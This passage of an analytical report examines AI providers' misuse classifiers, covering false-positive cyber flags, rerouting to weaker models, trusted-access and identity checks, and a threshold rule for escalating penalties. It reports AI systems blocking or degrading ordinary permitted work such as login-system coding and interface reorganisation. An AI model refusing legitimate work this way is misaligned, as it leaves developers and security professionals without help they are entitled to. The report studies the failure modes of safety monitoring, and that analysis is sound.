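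These percentages don't apply to ordinary traffic. The test consisted of borderline cases and examples that an earlier version had misclassified, so the monitor should make fewer mistakes on everyday requests. But dangerous requests are also much rarer in ordinary traffic, which lowers precision. OpenAI doesn't state what share of the test prompts were dangerous. If it was 10%, the figures would imply a false positive rate of about 15%, and a flag would raise the odds that a prompt was dangerous only about fivefold.

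A monitor can correctly flag a user who means no harm. OpenAI counts flags on "high risk dual-use" content as correct, and this content includes complex methods of breaking into software that penetration testers use legitimately. The probability that a flagged user means harm is therefore lower than the monitor's precision.

### Developers flagged by mistake

OpenAI's rerouting was also hard to notice at first. On 12 February, a user posted a log in *Ask HN* (2026) in which GPT-5.2 had answered a request on a day when the tool became noticeably slower. This is one person's evidence, but an OpenAI statement quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on the company's forum, supports it. OpenAI said it planned to notify users of rerouting in all its Codex coding tools.

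The notices had arrived by April, when *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) described the system. Vaughan found dozens of complaints on the tool's public issue tracker about mistaken flags. Ordinary work on login systems, cookies and file formats could trigger a flag. One user was flagged while reorganising the interface of their own software, with no security-related prompts. OpenAI's staff said the user's report would help them tune the classifier.

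Repeated flags can lead OpenAI to reroute everything an account sends until the user verifies their identity or the restriction ends. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a flag could carry over into unrelated conversations and that logging out did not clear it. At times, users whom the classifier had wrongly flagged could not access the verification process.

We can't calculate an error rate from these complaints, because we don't know how many developers had no trouble and outsiders can't check what each complainant typed. But OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) had warned that developers and security professionals might be affected while the company calibrated its classifiers.

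The same measure has also become harsher over time. In July, Vaughan (2026) described OpenAI rerouting requests from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5.2, the fallback model it had also used in February. Each time OpenAI improves its main model but keeps the old fallback, a wrongly flagged user loses more capability.

Warnings can leave users unsure what to change. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer describes receiving a warning, over what they say was normal business software, that didn't identify the prompt, the rule or what to avoid in future. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that a notice about an extra check doesn't by itself mean the company has found a violation. That is reassuring, but it doesn't tell developers how to avoid another notice.

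### Trusted access for security professionals

The wording of a request often doesn't show whether it is legitimate. OpenAI's example is "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone fixing their own program or preparing to attack another person's. To address this, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.3-Codex. The programme gives verified defenders more freedom. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this in April as a shift from restricting what models can do to checking who uses them. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

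The programme is now called Daybreak, and its two levels are Blue and Red. According to an OpenAI help page, an individual needs a paid plan, stronger account security and a physical security key, and must pass an identity check. Reviewers may also ask applicants what defensive work they want to do. Approval reduces the number of blocks but doesn't end them, and it doesn't cover every model. Under Blue, for instance, the advanced model GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards.

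OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue accounts it had already approved when it corrected a technical fault in its verification process. It said, "This was our error", and told the owners to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. It doesn't say whether the fault had let in people who didn't qualify. Either way, security professionals who had used the official route to avoid mistaken blocks lost access through no fault of their own. If an applicant fails verification and remains ineligible, support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it.

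A trusted-access programme also changes how suspicious unverified accounts look. In the earlier lateral movement example, a service had 10,000 hackers and 100,000 penetration testers, and about 6% of the accounts asking about the technique belonged to hackers. Suppose half the testers and 1% of the hackers pass verification.

| Accounts asking about lateral movement | Hackers | Testers | Share who are hackers |
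|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | 650 | 10,000 | 6% |
| Verified accounts | 6.5 | 5,000 | 0.1% |
| Unverified accounts | 643.5 | 5,000 | 11% |
| Unverified accounts if 90% of testers verify | 643.5 | 1,000 | 39% |

Verified testers benefit, since a flag on one of them is now very weak evidence of misuse. But unverified testers look more suspicious, even though their behaviour hasn't changed. Some of them may live in a region where Daybreak isn't available, lack the money for a paid plan or object to handing over their documents. The more successful the programme is, the more careful a provider has to be with legitimate users outside it.

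### Identity checks at Anthropic

Anthropic asks some Claude users to prove their identity before they use certain capabilities, or as part of checks on the platform's integrity. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Scans, digital licences and temporary paper documents don't count. Someone verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number.

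Another company, Persona Identities, collects and holds the documents. Anthropic can look at them when necessary, for instance to review an appeal, and says it doesn't use them to train its models. TechRadar reported in April that the plan had some users worried about how their data would be stored and used. They have reason to be cautious, because people can't change their faces after a leak the way they can change a password.

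Identity checks can limit a measure to the people it targets. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. General users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

A check is much weaker as evidence of what a user intends. Suppose 20 of 100 flagged users are offenders, and that 80% of the innocent users and 20% of the offenders complete the check. Of the 68 people who pass, 4 are offenders, so passing lowers the chance that a user is an offender from 20% to 6%. The other 32 are 16 offenders and 16 innocent users, so failing or declining the check raises the chance to only 50%, and a company that banned all 32 would be wrong half the time. Innocent users may fail because of a blurred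 photograph or an expired licence, and some refuse to hand over a passport.

### When to move to a harsher measure

The rule given earlier for a single measure compared it with doing nothing. A company with several measures has a more useful comparison available, between each measure and the next harsher one. Let p be the probability that the user is misusing the service. Let B be the extra harm that the harsher measure would prevent if so, and C the extra harm it would do to an innocent user. By the same reasoning as before, the move does more good than harm on average if

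p > C / (B + C)

Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so a company doesn't need a precise unit. If it thinks that wrongly banning an innocent user does four times as much harm as failing to ban an offender, it should ban only users it is more than 80% sure are offenders.

The next table applies the rule to someone suspected of hacking. The values are invented, and each B and C is relative to the row above. "Weaker model" means sending all the account's security requests to a weaker model for a week. Rerouting a single request would be milder than blocking it, since the user would still get an answer.

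| Measure | Extra harm prevented (B) | Extra harm if innocent (C) | Minimum p | At 1% | At 20% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block one answer | 199 | 1 | 0.5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weaker model for a week | 95 | 5 | 5% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Identity check | 90 | 10 | 10% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Suspension during an investigation | 60 | 40 | 40% | No | No | Yes |
| Ban | 40 | 160 | 80% | No | No | Yes |
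| Referral to the police | 100 | 1,900 | 95% | No | No | No |

At 1%, roughly the value of a single flag in the first worked example, the company should block the answer and leave the account alone. At 20%, it can use the weaker model and ask for identification, but it shouldn't lock the user out. At 90%, it can justify a ban but not a police report. The threshold for a police report would be much lower if the suspected crime were a killing, as in the cases in the previous section.

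The minimum probability rises with every row in this table, so the company can go down the rows and stop at the first measure whose minimum isn't met. This wouldn't work if almost every offender had a forged passport. The identity check would then prevent little harm, and the company should consider skipping it and comparing a suspension directly with the weaker model.

The rule also assumes that acting against a suspect harms only the suspect. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that when a business customer doesn't send OpenAI a separate identifier for each of its users, suspicious activity by one user can lead OpenAI to suspend access for the whole organisation. With the values in the table, suspending an organisation with 1,000 users would do about 40,000 units of harm to the other 999, whether or not the suspect was guilty. Even if the suspect were certainly guilty, the suspension would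 be justified only if it prevented at least that much harm. If the organisation supplies identifiers, OpenAI can limit just the one user, after warnings and a human review.

### When the possible harm is catastrophic

The rule seems to permit almost anything when B is large enough. Suppose that helping someone make a biological weapon would do 10 million units of harm. Banning an innocent user does 216 units of harm, the sum of the first five rows of the table. A ban would therefore be better than doing nothing if the user had a 0.002% chance of being an offender, or about 1 in 46,000. A company that took this literally could ban nearly every biology student who triggered its classifier.

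The case for a ban should count only the harm that a milder measure would not prevent. If sending the user's biology requests to a weaker model prevents 99.9% of the harm, only 10,000 units remain. Replacing that measure with a ban would do an innocent user another 210 units of harm, so the threshold for a ban rises to about 2%.

A reversible measure raises the threshold further because it gives the company time to gather evidence. Suppose the company suspends the account, investigates, and then either bans the user or restores access to the weaker model. If the investigation mistakenly clears 5% of offenders and correctly clears 95% of innocent users, banning at once prevents only 500 more units of harm per offender and does an average of 152 more units of harm to each innocent user. The threshold for an immediate ban is then 23%, more than 10,000 times what it was in the first calculation.

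These arguments are weaker against a hasty suspension. With the same values, the threshold for suspending a user and investigating is only about 0.6%, so a single flag could be enough. If the weaker model prevented 99.99% of the harm instead of 99.9%, the threshold would rise to about 6%. The level of suspicion that justifies locking a biologist out therefore depends heavily on how much harm the fallback model prevents. Anthropic says that Opus 5, the current fallback for biology, can't help a malicious user as much as Fable 5 can, but it doesn't say how large the difference is.

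If a single answer would do the damage, time to investigate does not help, and the company has to block that answer before anyone can review the case. Giving the user a weaker model also prevents little if the harm does not depend on the model, as with a planned shooting. The argument for telling the police then has to rest on what the police could prevent.

### The costs of mild measures

Even a small harm adds up when it affects a million people. In the first worked example, the classifier wrongly flagged 999,900 accounts. At the values in the table, blocking one answer on each would do 999,900 units of harm, as much as wrongly banning about 4,600 people. It would still be worthwhile, because blocking the 9,000 real offenders would prevent about 1.8 million units. But a company that judged its fairness only by its bans would miss most of the harm it did.

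The same people also lose answers repeatedly. If ten users each lose one answer, they can probably find what they need elsewhere. A security analyst who loses ten answers in a morning may have to stop using the tool. The value of C for one more block therefore rises with each block the user has already had, and a classifier that treats each request separately ignores this increase.

Restrictions can also harm people who never used the model. If an analyst can't get help finding a flaw in a hospital's software, an attacker may find it first. OpenAI acknowledges that restrictions meant to prevent harm have held back good-faith security work. When a company estimates how much harm a block would prevent, it should subtract the harm from attacks that defenders would have stopped with the model's help.

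Verification programmes help only those who can join. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is for organisations, so an independent biologist may be unable to join. Companies can also become careless with measures that seem harmless. A product manager who would worry about 1,000 mistaken bans may hardly notice 1 million mistaken fallbacks to a weaker model, especially if few users complain.

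### Checks for a graduated system

A user should at least know that a measure applies to them, what kind of activity it concerns, how long it will last and how to challenge it. Some of this already happens. According to a developer guide from Anthropic, when a classifier blocks a request, the response sent to the customer's software includes the category. The developer on OpenAI's forum who received an unexplained warning would have been much better off knowing the category and the date of the conversation.

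Mild measures should also expire unless new evidence appears. OpenAI's restrictions on business customers appear to last seven days, and a customer who needs access sooner can contact support. But OpenAI warned in an earlier version of its help page for users that negative feedback on a block "does not immediately remove account-level checks". Users also need a remedy that doesn't rely on the system that made the mistake, so identity verification can't be the only remedy if a flag can prevent someone from completing it.

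Strikes should also expire, but expiry only partly protects users who are often wrongly flagged. The firearms hobbyist from the earlier example sends about 250 messages a month, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them. If five strikes in a month trigger a suspension and strikes lapse at the end of each month, the hobbyist has an 11% chance of being suspended in a given month and a 75% chance of being suspended at least once in a year. The provider also has to correct the classifier or record that this user's flags have an innocent explanation.

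The company should have evidence that doesn't come from the classifier before it takes a measure it can't fully undo. These measures clearly include police referrals and bans that destroy someone's work. A victim's complaint would count as such evidence, but more strikes from the same classifier or a second reading of the flagged text would not.

Finally, the company should assess the precision of each measure separately. Reviewers could examine 400 randomly chosen cases for each, enough to estimate the share of correct decisions to within about five percentage points. Reviewing 400 fallbacks at five minutes each would take about 33 hours. Reviewers would have evidence to examine because Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, for 30 days, partly to help it find false positives. That retention reduces every user's privacy, and careful auditing is one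 of the better justifications for it. The company should also report results by profession where it can, because a good average may hide a poor result for biologists.

Even a good average for one measure doesn't show that every use of it was justified. Suppose a company suspends 100 accounts, of which 50 have a 95% chance of belonging to an offender and 50 have a 25% chance. The average is 60%, above the 40% that the table requires for a suspension, but the company shouldn't have suspended the 50 accounts at 25%. An audit should therefore look separately at the cases that only just qualified, because that is where the company is most likely to treat an innocent user too harshly.
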